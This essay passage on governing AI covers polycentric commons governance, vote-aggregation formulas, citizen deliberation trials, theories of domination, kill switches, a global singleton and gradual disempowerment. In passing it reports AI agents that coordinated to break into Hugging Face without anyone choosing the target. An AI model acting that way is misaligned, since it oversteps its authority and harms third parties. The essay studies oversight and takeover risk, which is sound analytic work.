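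Orban would therefore combine anchors with different weaknesses, so that one failure doesn't bring down the others. He also requires R to stay below 1 even if some anchors are compromised. This advice is sensible, but it assumes that anchors fail independently, the same assumption that went wrong in his formula. A powerful government could withdraw from a treaty and pressure the auditors within its borders in the same week. As long as the formula gives a better score when failures are correlated, it would make such a combination of anchors look safer than it is.

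*Can We Trust AI in 6G?* (2026) gives a more modest answer for mobile networks, where an AI agent would verify other AI systems. It relies on three safeguards to address the question of who would audit that agent. The agent must base each verdict on a specific clause of a published technical standard. Engineers can test it with systems built to follow or break a rule, so they know the right verdict in advance and can count how often the agent reaches it. The agent can block a decision but can't make one or change the network's settings.

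The permit office could test its human and automated reviewers in the same way, by planting applications with known faults and counting how many they catch. Orban would also measure τ this way in his trial. The result would be a measured number instead of an assumed one, but it would cover only the kinds of fault that someone had thought to plant. Many permit decisions also depend on judgement, such as whether a new road justifies the loss of a wetland, and nobody can define a correct answer to those beforehand. The power to block is also less safe there, because every mistaken block returns an application to the queue.

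## How can groups that disagree govern AI together?

Groups that disagree can let each community make most of its own decisions, decide together only on matters that affect other communities, and adopt shared rules that have support in every large group rather than just a bare majority overall. People have long governed water, forests and fisheries through local rules, and recent trials show that people with opposing views can often agree on rules for AI. But most of those trials produced only advice, and the approach is weakest where one group acting alone could endanger everyone.

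In plural governance, groups with different values share rule-making, and no group has the final say over all the others. Its designers have to choose which decisions are local, who has a voice and how to combine people's views, and any of these choices can change the result.

### Which decisions should be local?

A school can decide whether its pupils may use an AI tutor. If it chooses badly, most of the damage stays inside the school, and other schools can learn from the mistake. But firms have to share a format for recording what their AI agents do. Countries also need to decide together whether to allow the publication of a model that can help someone make a pathogen, since they all bear the risk if one of them allows it.

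*The Digital Gorilla* similarly divides powers between local and central bodies. Communities could refuse an AI system after assessing its likely effects, and an AI system's authority to make decisions would expire unless renewed. Central bodies could compel companies to hand over evidence, and could bar AI from decisions such as criminal sentences and asylum claims. Local powers allow experiments, while central powers deal with shocks that no community could handle alone. Some decisions fit neither level well. For example, a town that vetoes a diagnostic system at its regional hospital also denies it to patients from neighboring towns.

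Police research from the 1970s suggests dividing AI governance by task. Many American reformers wanted to merge small police departments, expecting large ones to be more efficient. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom and her colleagues compared departments that served similar neighbourhoods and found no case in which a large centralised department did better across their measures. But metropolitan areas were more efficient when only a few providers supplied crime laboratories and radio communication. The equivalent for AI might be a few well-equipped laboratories that test models and many local bodies that decide how to use them. Ostrom studied such arrangements under the name polycentric governance, in which several overlapping centres of authority each make and enforce some of the rules.

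### What Ostrom found

In 1968 the ecologist Garrett Hardin described a pasture open to everyone. Each herder gets the full benefit of adding a cow but shares the loss of grass with the others, so the herders keep adding cows until they ruin the pasture. Many readers concluded that only private ownership or government control could save a shared resource. The political scientist Elinor Ostrom found that many real pastures, fisheries and irrigation systems were not open to everyone. Their users had made rules about who could take what, and some of those arrangements had lasted for centuries.

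She also studied the problem in a laboratory. Eight people repeatedly decided how many tokens to invest in a shared resource that paid less as they overused it. They would have earned the most by investing 36 tokens in total, but standard game theory predicted they would invest 64. People who couldn't communicate invested even more than that. Once they could talk face to face, they frequently agreed on a limit and kept to it, although nobody could enforce it. Groups that talked and then chose to set up their own fines reached 90% of the best possible earnings, after subtracting the fines. When people could fine one another but not talk, the cost of the fines substantially reduced their earnings.

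In laboratory experiments, people often keep promises that a self-interested player in a prisoner's dilemma would break. But the participants were individuals in one room, playing for laboratory stakes. A company with investors to satisfy, or a government that fears a rival's army, may act more like that self-interested player.

Outside the laboratory, Ostrom's colleagues eventually compared 229 irrigation systems in Nepal. Systems run by farmers tended to produce more rice, share water more evenly and stay in better repair than those run by the government. Nobody assigned the systems to farmers or the government at random, so other differences may explain part of the gap, although an early analysis allowed for environmental differences.

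Ostrom looked for specific rules that all the lasting systems shared, but the rules varied too much from place to place, so she identified eight broader conditions instead. A later review of more than 100 studies found that about two thirds supported these conditions. *From Firms to Computation* (2025) explains the conditions in evolutionary terms, as ways to weaken destructive competition inside a group so that cooperation benefits its members.

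*Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) applies the eight conditions to five resources: data, computing power, models, knowledge (including tests of models) and energy. Copying a data set doesn't use it up, but storing, cleaning and documenting it takes labour and money, so a group still has to decide who contributes. The paper's examples include data cooperatives, whose members own the body that manages their data, and BigScience, a collaboration that trained an openly licensed language model on a publicly funded supercomputer. This classification shows which arrangements exist, but not whether they work better than companies.

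Small shared projects can meet Ostrom's conditions much more easily than the leading models can.

| Ostrom's condition | A shared data pool or computer | Leading models worldwide |
|---|---|---|
| **Clear boundaries** | Met: it has a list of members | Lacking: the risks reach people who never joined |
| **Rules that suit local conditions, with costs in line with benefits** | Possible | Mostly lacking: a few companies earn the income and everyone shares the risks |
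| **Users can change the rules** | Met in a cooperative | Lacking: companies and governments write them |
| **Monitors are users or answer to them** | Possible | Mostly lacking: companies largely monitor themselves |
| **Penalties start low and rise** | Possible: a warning, then suspension, then expulsion | Partly met, for example in the EU |
| **Quick, cheap ways to settle disputes** | Possible | Mostly lacking |
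| **Governments respect the group's right to make rules** | Depends on the country | Lacking: users have no such group |
| **Several connected levels of organisation** | Possible | Partly met: the levels exist but connect poorly |

Boundaries are hardest to set around published models. The people of a village know which families may use their water and can close a gate to the rest. But once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers that make it work), anyone can copy them, and no group can cut off a user who runs a private copy.

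In Ostrom's evidence, monitoring by users matters a great deal. Among 178 groups of forest users, those that monitored more tended to have denser forests. A farmer at the end of a canal soon notices when somebody upstream takes too much water. AI is harder for its users to monitor because they see a model's answers but not its training or what other customers do with it.

Successful groups usually began with a small penalty and raised it for repeat offenders, which let a member who had made a mistake return. In the repeated game described earlier, each firm stops cooperating forever after a single breach. Ostrom and her colleagues found no real group that punished its members this way. But a penalty that starts low is a poor defence against an irreversible AI release.

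Ostrom did not assume that local success would carry over to the whole world. In *Revisiting the Commons*, Ostrom, Burger and colleagues count large resources that depend on international cooperation among the most difficult cases. Climate change is one such case and resembles AI risk more than a pasture does, because emissions in one country harm people in all the others. In *A polycentric approach for coping with climate change*, Ostrom (2009) argued that a policy adopted only at the global level was unlikely to earn enough trust from citizens and firms. She also thought a single world authority would suffer from free-riding. She preferred to let smaller bodies try different policies and compare the results, with shared information and monitoring at every level.

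This suits emissions because every cut helps. If 19 out of 20 equally large countries cut theirs, the world gets most of the benefit. If 19 countries prevent the release of a model that can help make a pathogen and one doesn't, the world may get very little. Suppose each country has a 99% chance of preventing a release, and their failures are independent. The chance that all 20 succeed is:

0.99^20 ≈ 0.82

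The experiments Ostrom recommends would be reckless with such a model. They make far more sense for AI tutors or hospital software, where a failed local rule does limited harm and other communities can avoid the same mistake.

### Who has a voice?

Suppose a county has to decide whether its hospital may use AI to rank patients on a waiting list. An open meeting will attract people with spare time and strong opinions. Choosing residents by lottery gives a better cross-section, though people who accept the invitation may differ from those who decline. Reserving seats for unions, churches and patient groups brings in people who know the subject, but a union's leader may not share the views of its members. Patients from outside the county have no vote under any of these methods unless the organisers include them.

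*The Digital Gorilla* treats some AI systems as a fourth "societal actor" whose power governance has to balance, alongside people, the state and enterprises. A system qualifies if others have to plan around it, treat its outputs as decisions, and can't easily bypass it. One example is a fraud-detection system that leads a bank to freeze a customer's account. The paper doesn't say that AI systems are conscious or should have legal rights. It compares them to companies, which can legally own property and be sued although nobody thinks a company has a mind.

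This test is too broad because a traffic light passes it. Drivers have to plan around the light, treat red as an instruction, and can't easily bypass it. The proposal lists further qualities, such as opacity and drawing on information from large numbers of people, which would rule out the traffic light. But a secret credit-scoring formula from the 1990s would probably still pass, and it seems odd to call the formula an actor when a lender chose to use it.

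The comparison with companies also fails on responsibility. A company has assets a court can seize and directors who must answer for it. *The Digital Gorilla* accepts that AI's legitimacy is "entirely derivative", meaning it comes from the people and institutions that rely on the system. In one of its cases, software at Britain's Department for Work and Pensions wrongly flagged about 200,000 legitimate benefit claims as possible fraud. Those claimants needed an official who could correct the mistake. Calling the software an actor wouldn't give them one, and it might help the department shift the blame. The proposal leaves liability to later work.

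The premise is more useful for agents that do something nobody asked for, such as those that broke into Hugging Face. No person or company chose that target, so the decision couldn't be traced to a human. But the agents ran on OpenAI's systems, so a regulator would still have a company to deal with.

The proposed balance of power among the four actors has another problem. In a constitution, courts check governments because people want them to. *The Digital Gorilla* lists ways AI acts on the other three actors, including manipulating people's choices, undermining the state with misinformation and outpacing regulators. Nobody designing a constitution would want to preserve such "checks". The proposal's practical measures also don't depend on treating AI as an actor, since a legislature that regards AI as a tool can still give towns a veto, set expiry dates or ban AI from sentencing.

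### How should votes be combined?

Suppose a city asks 100 residents about two possible rules for its AI assistant. Each resident can support both rules, one or neither. Sixty residents belong to group A and 40 to group B.

| | Support in A | Support in B | Total votes | Support in A × support in B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Proposal X** | 90% (54 people) | 25% (10 people) | 64 | 0.225 |
| **Proposal Y** | 60% (36 people) | 60% (24 people) | 60 | 0.36 |

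X wins if the city counts votes, and Y wins if it multiplies the groups' support. Multiplying protects B because very low support in either group pulls down the whole score, so a proposal can't win just by pleasing the larger group. The drawback is that the city rejects the rule with more supporters.

Pol.is, the consultation software used in Taiwan, applies a version of this multiplication. It adds one imaginary supporter and one imaginary opponent to each group, so a group with no supporters lowers the score without reducing it to zero.

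The result also depends on who counts as a group. In the next table, nobody changes a vote.

| How the city divides the 100 people | Score for X | Score for Y | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A (60) and B (40)** | 0.225 | 0.36 | Y |
| **Three groups of 20 from A, each with A's views, and B (40)** | 0.182 | 0.130 | X |
| **Two age groups of 50, with supporters spread evenly** | 0.410 | 0.360 | X |

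In the second row, the majority wins by registering as three groups. The city can prevent this by weighting each group by its share of the population:

X: 0.9^0.6 × 0.25^0.4 ≈ 0.54

Y: 0.6^0.6 × 0.6^0.4 = 0.60

With these weights, splitting A has no effect and Y wins. But if the city divides people by age instead, X still wins, 0.64 to 0.60. A formula can't determine whether age or membership of A and B is the difference that matters.

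Pol.is groups people who vote alike on many statements, so no one has to define the groups. Organisers still have some influence, since the software can sort people only by the statements it shows them.

Counting supporters also ignores how strongly people feel. Quadratic voting, which the economist Glen Weyl helped develop, gives each person a budget of credits, and *n* votes on one proposal cost *n*² credits. If 60 people each spend 4 credits on proposal X, it gets 120 votes. If 40 people each spend 25 credits on proposal Y, it gets 200 votes and wins, but its supporters have fewer credits left for other decisions. The method is easy to cheat with false accounts. One person with 100 credits can buy 10 votes, but the same credits spread over 100 accounts would buy 100 votes. In *What Humanity Needs To Flourish In The Next Decade*, Weyl, Evans and White call for credentials that would let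 people prove they are unique people without revealing who they are.

### What have the trials achieved?

Taiwan held its best-known trial of citizen deliberation on AI in 2024, when investment scams using deepfakes were widespread. Stanger reports that the Ministry of Digital Affairs recruited 447 citizens through a text-message lottery, matched them to the population and had them deliberate online about what platforms should do. Many at first wanted to make platforms reveal how their algorithms worked, but support fell by 27.5 percentage points after they weighed the drawbacks. Almost nine in ten backed requiring platforms to detect and label AI-generated content. The citizens' conclusions weren't binding, but within months Taiwan passed an anti-fraud law that set disclosure rules for deepfakes and made platforms take responsibility for fraudulent advertisements.

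A random sample of 447 has a margin of error of at most about 5 percentage points, so the support for labelling is clear even if the sample was imperfect. The citizens' effect on the law is harder to judge, since a government facing a wave of scams might have passed something similar without them. Stanger also cites Tang's account that trust in Taiwan's government rose from about 9% in 2014 to more than 70% in 2020. Taiwan elected a new government and faced a pandemic in those years, so the rise is weak evidence for any one method.

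Bowling Green, Kentucky, used the same software for a month-long consultation on what the area should become over the next 25 years. Nearly 8,000 people responded with 4,000 ideas, which residents then voted on. Stanger mentions no requirement that local leaders adopt any of them. About 5% of the county's nearly 150,000 residents took part. A group of 447 people chosen by lottery can represent a population better than 8,000 who chose to respond, although the larger exercise probably collected more ideas.

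In 2023, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project used Pol.is to write rules for a chatbot, in a study called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans submitted 1,127 statements and cast more than 38,000 votes. The researchers turned statements with broad support into a set of principles and trained a model to follow them. The model performed about as well on language and mathematics tests as one trained on Anthropic's own principles, and it showed less bias across nine social categories. The results did not bind Anthropic, but it later added one principle from the study, on disability rights, to the rules for its Claude 3 models.

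Researchers at Google DeepMind tested an AI mediator, the Habermas Machine, in a study published in 2024. Members of small groups in Britain wrote down their opinions on a political question. The system drafted statements that the group might accept, predicted how each member would rank them and combined the predictions to choose one. The members criticised the chosen statement, and the system revised it. More than 5,000 people took part. They preferred the AI's statements to those of human mediators 56% of the time, and their views moved closer together. The statements were not binding, however, and people may accept a compromise more easily when they don't have to live under it.

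Community Notes, the crowdsourced corrections that Meta copied from the social network X, have a more direct effect. The software publishes a note if people who usually disagree rate it as helpful. Weyl and colleagues report that the notes roughly halve resharing of the posts they correct, and that TikTok has also copied the idea. The raters' decision takes effect without anyone's approval, but only because the company set up the software that way, and the company can change the formula. A correct note also stays hidden if only one side finds it helpful.

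Weyl and colleagues also describe Team Mirai, a Japanese political party that uses AI to gather citizens' comments continuously and turn them into policy proposals. The comments don't bind the party, and its proposals need parliament's approval to become law. Weyl has founded several organisations that promote such methods, so he writes as an advocate.

### Plurality and its critics

Weyl and Tang set out the wider theory in *Plurality*, a 2024 book written with many other contributors. They see society as a set of overlapping groups, rather than as separate individuals or a single public with one will. A person may belong to a profession, a religion and a town, each with different opponents. Weyl and Tang think that differences between such groups can cause conflict but also produce new ideas, and that technology should help people cooperate without making them alike. They oppose both leaving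 AI to markets and letting a small group of experts decide.

Belonging to overlapping groups can also make defeat easier to accept, because someone who loses as a member of a religion may win as a member of a union. Weyl and colleagues suggest that AI assistants could show users how each of their communities views an issue and where those communities agree and differ.

Critics can reply that these processes are too slow. Weyl and colleagues recount that Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours of the government's order. No citizens' assembly could have met in that time, but one could decide in advance who may order a shutdown and for how long, and review the order afterwards. *The Digital Gorilla* also warns that adding more bodies can lead to "governance theater", in which committees multiply while decisions stall.

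Organisers can address low turnout by choosing participants by lot, paying them and offering childcare, so that the result depends less on who has free time. It is harder to stop the organisers themselves from steering the result, since they choose the question, the briefing papers and which statements to delete as duplicates. Publishing every statement, vote and edit would let outsiders check for this. Taiwan has also placed trained officials in its ministries to keep citizens involved as policies develop, which should make citizens' proposals harder to ignore. But an organiser can still avoid the most important questions. For example, a company might ask the public how its chatbot should behave but not whether it should build a more powerful one.

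Protecting minorities can also give them too much power. Suppose one group makes up 95% of the population and another makes up 5%. A strict safety test has the support of 90% of the large group and 10% of the small one, or about 86% of everyone. A weak test has 40% support in both. Multiplying the two groups' support gives the strict test 0.09 and the weak one 0.16, so the weak test wins. Weighting the groups by using their population shares as exponents reverses the result, 0.81 to 0.40, but leaves the small group with little protection when it needs it. A city could use the unweighted formula only for decisions that affect basic rights, though it would then have to agree on what those rights are.

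Some values conflict in ways no formula can reconcile. Suppose one group thinks an AI assistant should help a dying patient learn about assisted dying, and another considers this complicity in killing. Software that looks for shared ground may find that both groups want honest answers and better care for the dying, but this doesn't settle whether the assistant should help. Plural governance can let the groups differ. A religious hospital and a secular one could each set rules for its own assistant. *Governing Coordination in the Age of AI*, an online report, likewise argues that separate authorities can stay connected without permanent consensus. When a problem keeps recurring, the correction has to reach whoever can change its source, and that body has to respond.

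Letting each group set its own rules doesn't help when one group's choice settles the matter for everyone. If some countries want to publish the weights of a powerful model and others consider it too dangerous, one side has to lose. The losing side can ask for a hearing, published reasons and a date to reconsider the decision. But if the weights are published, reconsidering would come too late for those who opposed it, because other people would already have copies.

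## When does coordination become domination?

Coordination becomes domination when people can't leave an arrangement without serious loss and someone can change or apply its rules without answering to them. Under the best-known modern theory of domination, holding that power is enough, even if the holder never abuses it.

### The kindly master

A slave whose master never stops him from doing what he wants is still a slave, because the master could change her mind tomorrow and nothing would hold her back. The philosopher Philip Pettit uses this kind of case to distinguish freedom from luck. In *Domination and Subordination* (2026), he holds that one agent dominates another's choice if it has the power to interfere in that choice more or less at will. Interference includes removing an option, replacing it with a more burdensome one, or misrepresenting it. A body that supervised AI systems could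 do all three by blocking an agent's action, charging a fee for it, or falsely telling the user that a service was down.

In Pettit's example, an employer could fire staff for talking about politics but lets them say what they like at election time. They speak freely, but only with the employer's permission. The online magazine Persuasion gives an example from the 1760s. The British Parliament repealed the Stamp Act, a tax on the American colonies, but declared that it had the right to impose such taxes whenever it wished. The colonists were therefore still dominated, even though they no longer had to pay the tax.

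Pettit objects to this kind of power only where it affects basic liberties, the choices people need to flourish in their own society, such as speaking, moving house and making contracts. The list changes with technology. A power to switch off a video game hardly matters, but a power to switch off someone's AI agent could become serious if people needed agents to apply for jobs or deal with their banks. Pettit also assumes that the domination of a group matters only for its effect on the individuals in it. An AI company therefore has a weaker complaint against its regulator than a user has against a company that can cut them off.

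Freedom does not require perfect protection. Under Pettit's "eyeball test," people need only be secure enough to look one another in the eye, without good reason to fear or defer to anyone because of that person's power to interfere with them.

### How a shared rule can turn

In *A General Theory of Domination and Justice*, the political theorist Frank Lovett (2010) breaks domination into conditions that are easier to check. He argues that people are dominated to the extent that they depend on a relationship in which someone else has arbitrary power over them, and more power than they have in return. In his account, people are more dependent the harder it would be for them to leave, and power is arbitrary if no effective rules or procedures constrain it.

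MacRae argues in *Does domination require unequal power?* that unequal power must be a separate condition for domination. If two equally strong firms can each block the other's agents at will, both have arbitrary power, but it would be odd to call either one the other's master.

A shared rule can meet these conditions one at a time. Suppose 100 firms trade through AI agents, and each trading partner is worth $1,000 a year to a firm. Some of the firms set up a registry to keep out fraudulent agents, and members agree to trade only with one another.

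| Members | A member's trade inside the registry | Its trade if it left alone | The most the operator could charge before it left |
|---|---|---|---|
| **60** | $59,000 | $40,000 | $19,000 |
| **80** | $79,000 | $20,000 | $59,000 |
| **100** | $99,000 | $0 | $99,000 |

Every firm had a good reason to join the registry. Once all of them have joined, they could move to a rival registry together and lose nothing, but a firm that moved alone would lose all its trade, so each waits for the others. This is a coordination problem like choosing a record format, except that it now benefits the registry's operator.

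When firms can't easily leave a registry, its operator dominates them if it can change the terms alone, perhaps under a clause that lets it update the rules "for security reasons". If changes need the approval of two thirds of the members, the firms still depend on the registry, but the operator doesn't dominate them. The operator can gain the power to act alone years before any fee rises, so members who watch only the fees will miss it.

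Philosophers disagree about what makes such a power arbitrary. *What is arbitrary power?* (2017) sets out three views and objects to all of them. Lovett considers power arbitrary when it is unconstrained. Pettit originally considered it arbitrary when nothing forces it to follow the interests of the people subject to it, and more recently when those people don't control it. If the registry published a strict procedure for setting fees and a court enforced it, but the members had no say in the procedure, the operator's power would be arbitrary on Pettit's recent view but not on Lovett's. Many designs for AI governance offer published rules, audits and logs, which do more to meet Lovett's standard than Pettit's.

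### Does domination need a dominator?

Lovett and Pettit hold that only agents, whether individuals or organised groups, can dominate. Others think social structures can too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) describes the "labor republicans" of the industrial age, who saw that workers could often choose their boss but not whether to have one. A worker still looking for a job has no particular master yet, but is already unfree to refuse one. William Clare Roberts finds a similar idea in Marx, for whom producers have to make whatever is most profitable or go out of business, and competing only reinforces the market. Dorothea Gädeke and Rafeeq Hasan emphasise laws and customs that give some people lower standing than others, which no individual can undo by behaving decently.

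The usual reply is that structures give people the power to dominate but don't dominate anyone themselves. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, accept that domination usually depends on such structures, and that many people can share responsibility for it. Northerners who enforced the Fugitive Slave Act helped maintain slavery without owning slaves. But Lovett and Pettit say that a structure dominates only "in a derived sense", by making it possible for someone to be a master.

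Warehouse software is a useful test. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites Yanis Varoufakis's account of "algo-bosses", programs that assign work and cut the hours of people who fall behind, typically with no way to challenge the result. If the company could reprogram the software, the company dominates the workers and the software is its tool. The structural view does better if every warehouse uses similar software and any firm that stopped would go bankrupt, because one manager's decision to stop using it would not free any workers.

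The two sides may still want the same remedy. Pettit says a complaint about injustice doesn't need a culprit. People can address it to whoever can fix the problem, usually the state, even if the state didn't cause it. For the warehouse, the remedy could be a law giving workers a right to appeal to a person. The disagreement matters more for a system that spans many countries, because there is no world government to receive the complaint.

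### Could any large crowd dominate you?

If the mere power to interfere counts as domination, then people always seem to be dominated, because some group could stop almost anything a person does by acting together. Keith Dowding called this the coalition problem. Simpson (2017) used it in *The Impossibility of Republican Freedom* to argue that nobody can be free in Pettit's sense.

Simpson imagines a slave with three kind masters, any two of whom could together overpower him. Pettit holds that one master's kindness doesn't make a slave free, so it is hard to see why the kindness of three would. Simpson then describes a Dalit, a member of India's lowest castes, drawing water from a village well where upper-caste villagers once lynched people for doing so. The villagers have all come to reject caste, and the man no longer thinks about the danger. But only their beliefs have changed, and on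 Pettit's theory other people's good intentions are never enough to make someone free.

Pettit can't easily deny that unorganised crowds have power, because his own account of freedom relies on it. He says that citizens are free only if they could resist their government together, even if they aren't doing so now. Simpson argues that people who could join forces against a government could also join forces against any one of their neighbours. So either the people are too weak to restrain the state, which then dominates everyone, or they are strong enough to dominate each individual. Simpson concludes that freedom has to rest partly on civic virtue.

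Lovett and Pettit reply that a group has the power to act together only under certain conditions. A woman might jog through a park every evening, and any two of her neighbours might be strong enough to overpower her. Even if two of them want to, they can't do it unless each knows what the other wants and they have an obvious plan, such as a time and place to meet. Asking around for an accomplice would be risky. By contrast, a Black customer entering a café full of white racists in the early twentieth-century American South faced a group with this power. Everyone there knew that if one person told him to leave, the rest would back that person up.

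Pettit adds that democratic citizens have ready-made plans for voting, suing and protesting, but none for persecuting a particular neighbour. Similarly, drivers who follow the rules of the road can together avoid collisions, but this gives them no power to attack cyclists together. The philosopher Niko Kolodny objects that the people could stop restraining the state and let it do the persecuting. Pettit answers that a plan for restraining a government doesn't include a plan for ceasing to restrain it. This answer is incomplete, because an election is also a ready-made plan, and a majority can use it to choose a party that promises to persecute a minority. The minority's protection then comes from the rest of Pettit's system, especially independent courts and laws that treat like cases alike.

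The reply to Simpson also makes people's safety from crowds depend partly on how hard it is for crowds to organise. This is awkward for AI governance because coordination systems exist to make organising easier. A hundred firms that would never have agreed to boycott the same person could do it with one entry in a shared blacklist. OpenAI's agents could attack Hugging Face together only after they found a way to exchange messages.

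The same reasoning limits what a designer gains by dividing control. Simpson mentions a nuclear launch that needs three officials to turn their keys together. Suppose three governments each held a key to an AI kill switch. None could use it alone, which would protect against one rogue government. But the three would know one another and have a rehearsed procedure, so they would already meet Lovett and Pettit's conditions for a group that can dominate. Someone outside the three would still have to restrain them.

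### Four questions to ask of any system

According to Pettit, a state could dominate its citizens if it had the power to keep them inside its borders, treat similar people differently, or choose whatever laws it liked for everyone. Citizens can restrain it through constitutional limits, by choosing who governs, and by contesting decisions in court, in the media or on the streets. Together with Lovett's condition of dependence, this suggests asking of any AI governance system whether the people affected can leave, contest its decisions, change its rules, and remove those who enforce them.

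A "no" to the first question does not always mean domination. Everyone has to live under some state, and Pettit doesn't count that as a sign of any state's power. But a "no" does make the other three answers more important. Losing a dispute isn't domination either. Pettit's "tough-luck test" is whether people who dislike a decision, such as one to build a prison near their homes, have good reason to think the system would have reached it without any hostility towards them.

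| | External kill switch | Compulsory agent registry | Local charter that expires |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Can people leave?** | Only while connection is voluntary | No, by design | Yes, if another provider has what they need |
| **Can they contest a decision?** | The Sentinel abstracts name no appeal body | Only if the law provides a hearing | Before the local board, unless the charter adds an outside appeal |
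| **Can they change the rule?** | The abstracts don't explain how | Through the legislature that created it | Yes, if they have a say when the charter comes up for renewal |
| **Can they remove the enforcers?** | The abstracts don't explain how | Indirectly, through elections | Yes, if they choose the board |

The designer of a kill switch could make every shutdown lapse after, say, 72 hours unless a court extended it. The operator could still act in an emergency but could not decide alone how long the emergency lasted. People would also need to know that a shutdown had occurred, because nobody would appeal an intervention that the operator had passed off as a technical fault.

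An expiring charter protects a majority better than it protects one resident whose family the board dislikes, and it does nothing for her until the term ends. Expiry would also be dangerous for some rules. If a ban on releasing models that can make pathogens expired every three years unless renewed, its opponents would need to block renewal only once to end it.

*Governance Models* would add recall votes and rotation of roles to such term limits. It also requires that people can understand who holds power, what that power can do and how to revoke it. People would most need a recall when an official refused to leave, but the page doesn't specify who would carry it out in that case.

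### What a registry lets the centre see

A later and worse government could misuse the information that a compulsory registry gathers, a danger that the four questions can miss. In *Seeing Like a State* (1998), the anthropologist James Scott called a society "legible" when officials can read it from records, such as maps, permanent surnames and standard measures. A state can hardly collect taxes fairly or trace an epidemic without such records, but it can also use them to target people. One of Scott's examples is a map that Amsterdam's statistics office made in 1941, under German occupation, with each dot standing for ten Jews. He notes that officials could in principle have used the same information to feed people as easily as to deport them.

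A register that linked every AI agent to a verified owner and recorded what the agent did would also record what people buy, read and ask. The four questions concern who holds power now, but the records might still exist after all the officials who promised to use them well have left office. A safer register would identify each agent by a code and leave the owners' names with a separate body, which would release them only under a court order. This would slow investigators down, and the protection would fail if one government controlled both bodies.

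Scott also warns about what records leave out. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, German foresters replaced mixed woodland with rows of a single species because timber was the only product they recorded. The first crop did very well, but later ones did much worse because the foresters had cleared away the undergrowth and variety that kept the soil healthy. Villagers also lost their grazing and firewood. A central AI supervisor could repeat the mistake by rewarding whatever its dashboard measures. Agents might then all pass the same tests while sharing a weakness that the tests don't measure.

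Scott attributed the worst disasters to legibility combined with planners' great confidence in their own science, a state willing to use force, and a society too weak to resist. He did not think legibility was enough on its own. This helps explain why a tax office's records seldom lead to catastrophe in a functioning democracy but become dangerous after a coup.

*Governance Models* calls for a different sort of legibility, in which citizens can see what their rulers are doing. An architecture could make agents' owners transparent to the supervisor while keeping the supervisor's own decisions secret. In a better one, the supervisor would at least publish how often it intervened, on what grounds, and how often it was wrong.

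### The case for one global authority

The best argument for accepting concentrated power is that some dangers must be prevented without exception. In *What Is a Singleton?* (2006), Bostrom defined a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. It would be able to prevent threats to its own supremacy and control the major features of its domain. A singleton could be a democratic world government, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful AI. Bostrom argued that it could end arms races and other destructive competition because it would have no rivals.

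Bostrom strengthened the case in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019). He compares inventions to balls drawn from an urn. Most so far have been beneficial or mixed, but one might be black, meaning that by default it destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons need rare materials and large factories, but Bostrom asks what would have happened if physicists had found a way to make them from ordinary glass and metal. No one could have taken the discovery back, and in any large population a few people would want to use it.

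Hypothetical numbers show how demanding this is. Suppose one person in a million would set off such a weapon, or 8,000 people in a world of eight billion. If police stopped 99.9% of them, 8 would remain. Even if police stopped 99.99%, an average of 0.8 would remain. Penalties don't deter people who expect to die in the attack, so police would have to intervene beforehand.

Bostrom concludes that a general ability to survive such inventions would require extremely effective preventive policing and strong global governance. He imagines everyone wearing a device with cameras and microphones, which he gives the deliberately sinister name "freedom tag". AI would monitor the recordings for signs of forbidden work. In some scenarios the surveillance would have to be in place before the invention, so people would have to accept it without knowing whether they needed it.

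He also gives strong reasons against building this. A tyrant could use surveillance on that scale, and global governance could make the tyranny permanent. He presents his hypothesis as a reason to build it that other reasons may outweigh, and he doesn't claim to know that the urn contains a black ball. He warns in his singleton paper that if a singleton goes bad, the whole civilization goes bad.

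The economist Bryan Caplan presses this point in *The Totalitarian Threat* (2008). Past totalitarian states had freer neighbours, which gave their subjects somewhere to flee and showed them that life could be better. A world government would have no neighbours. On the four questions, nobody could leave it, and if it turned tyrannical it would abolish the other three rights too. Small annual risks also add up. If a global authority had a 0.5% chance each year of becoming an irremovable tyranny, the chance over a century would be:

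1 − 0.995^100 ≈ 39%

A 0.5% annual risk of catastrophe without the authority gives the same figure, so the comparison depends on two probabilities that nobody knows.

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, offers an alternative in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He would speed up technologies that help defenders more than attackers, such as cleaner indoor air against pandemics and more secure software, so that safety depends less on a central power. Bostrom likewise recommends developing protective technologies before dangerous ones. Defensive technologies reduce the number of threats that need a world authority, but they wouldn't help against a weapon with no defence.

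Controls can also be much narrower than universal surveillance. Governments limit nuclear weapons mainly by monitoring uranium and plutonium. If the most dangerous AI models need scarce chips to train, a body with power over only those chips could prevent many disasters without intruding on people's daily lives. The case for broader controls gets stronger if such models become cheap to train or somebody publishes their weights.

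### Losing influence without a takeover

People could also lose control without a tyrant. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states have served human needs partly because they depend on people. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can do these jobs more cheaply, institutions will have a reason to replace people, and those that refuse may lose to competitors that go ahead.

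A government that raises most of its money by taxing wages has to keep workers reasonably content, because a general strike would ruin it. If it raised nearly all its money from AI companies instead, it could ignore the strike. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue and need their citizens' consent less. Economic, political and cultural changes would also reinforce one another. Wealth from automated firms could pay for lobbying, and AI-written media could make the new arrangements seem natural.

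Citizens might still have the formal right to vote, sue and protest after all this, so the answer to all four questions would be "yes" on paper. But a vote matters only if officials carry out the result, and Kulveit and colleagues worry that officials would have less and less reason to do so. The questions therefore need a practical test, such as whether anyone has recently overturned a decision or removed an official against the wishes of those in charge.

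People could come to depend on systems they don't control even if nobody intended it. On Pettit's strict view, this might not be domination until some person or organisation gained the power to interfere at will. On the structural view, domination could begin earlier, once people could no longer refuse to depend on those systems. A monitor looking for such a person or organisation might find one only when it was too late to act.

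Critics can point out that people don't need to work to have influence. Pensioners produce little for the market, but politicians court them because they vote. People could also own shares in automated companies and live on the profits. Kulveit and colleagues could answer that pensioners live in states that still depend on human workers, police and soldiers, and that owners need somebody to enforce their property rights. The example of pensioners would be stronger evidence if a country had stayed democratic for generations without needing its people's labour.

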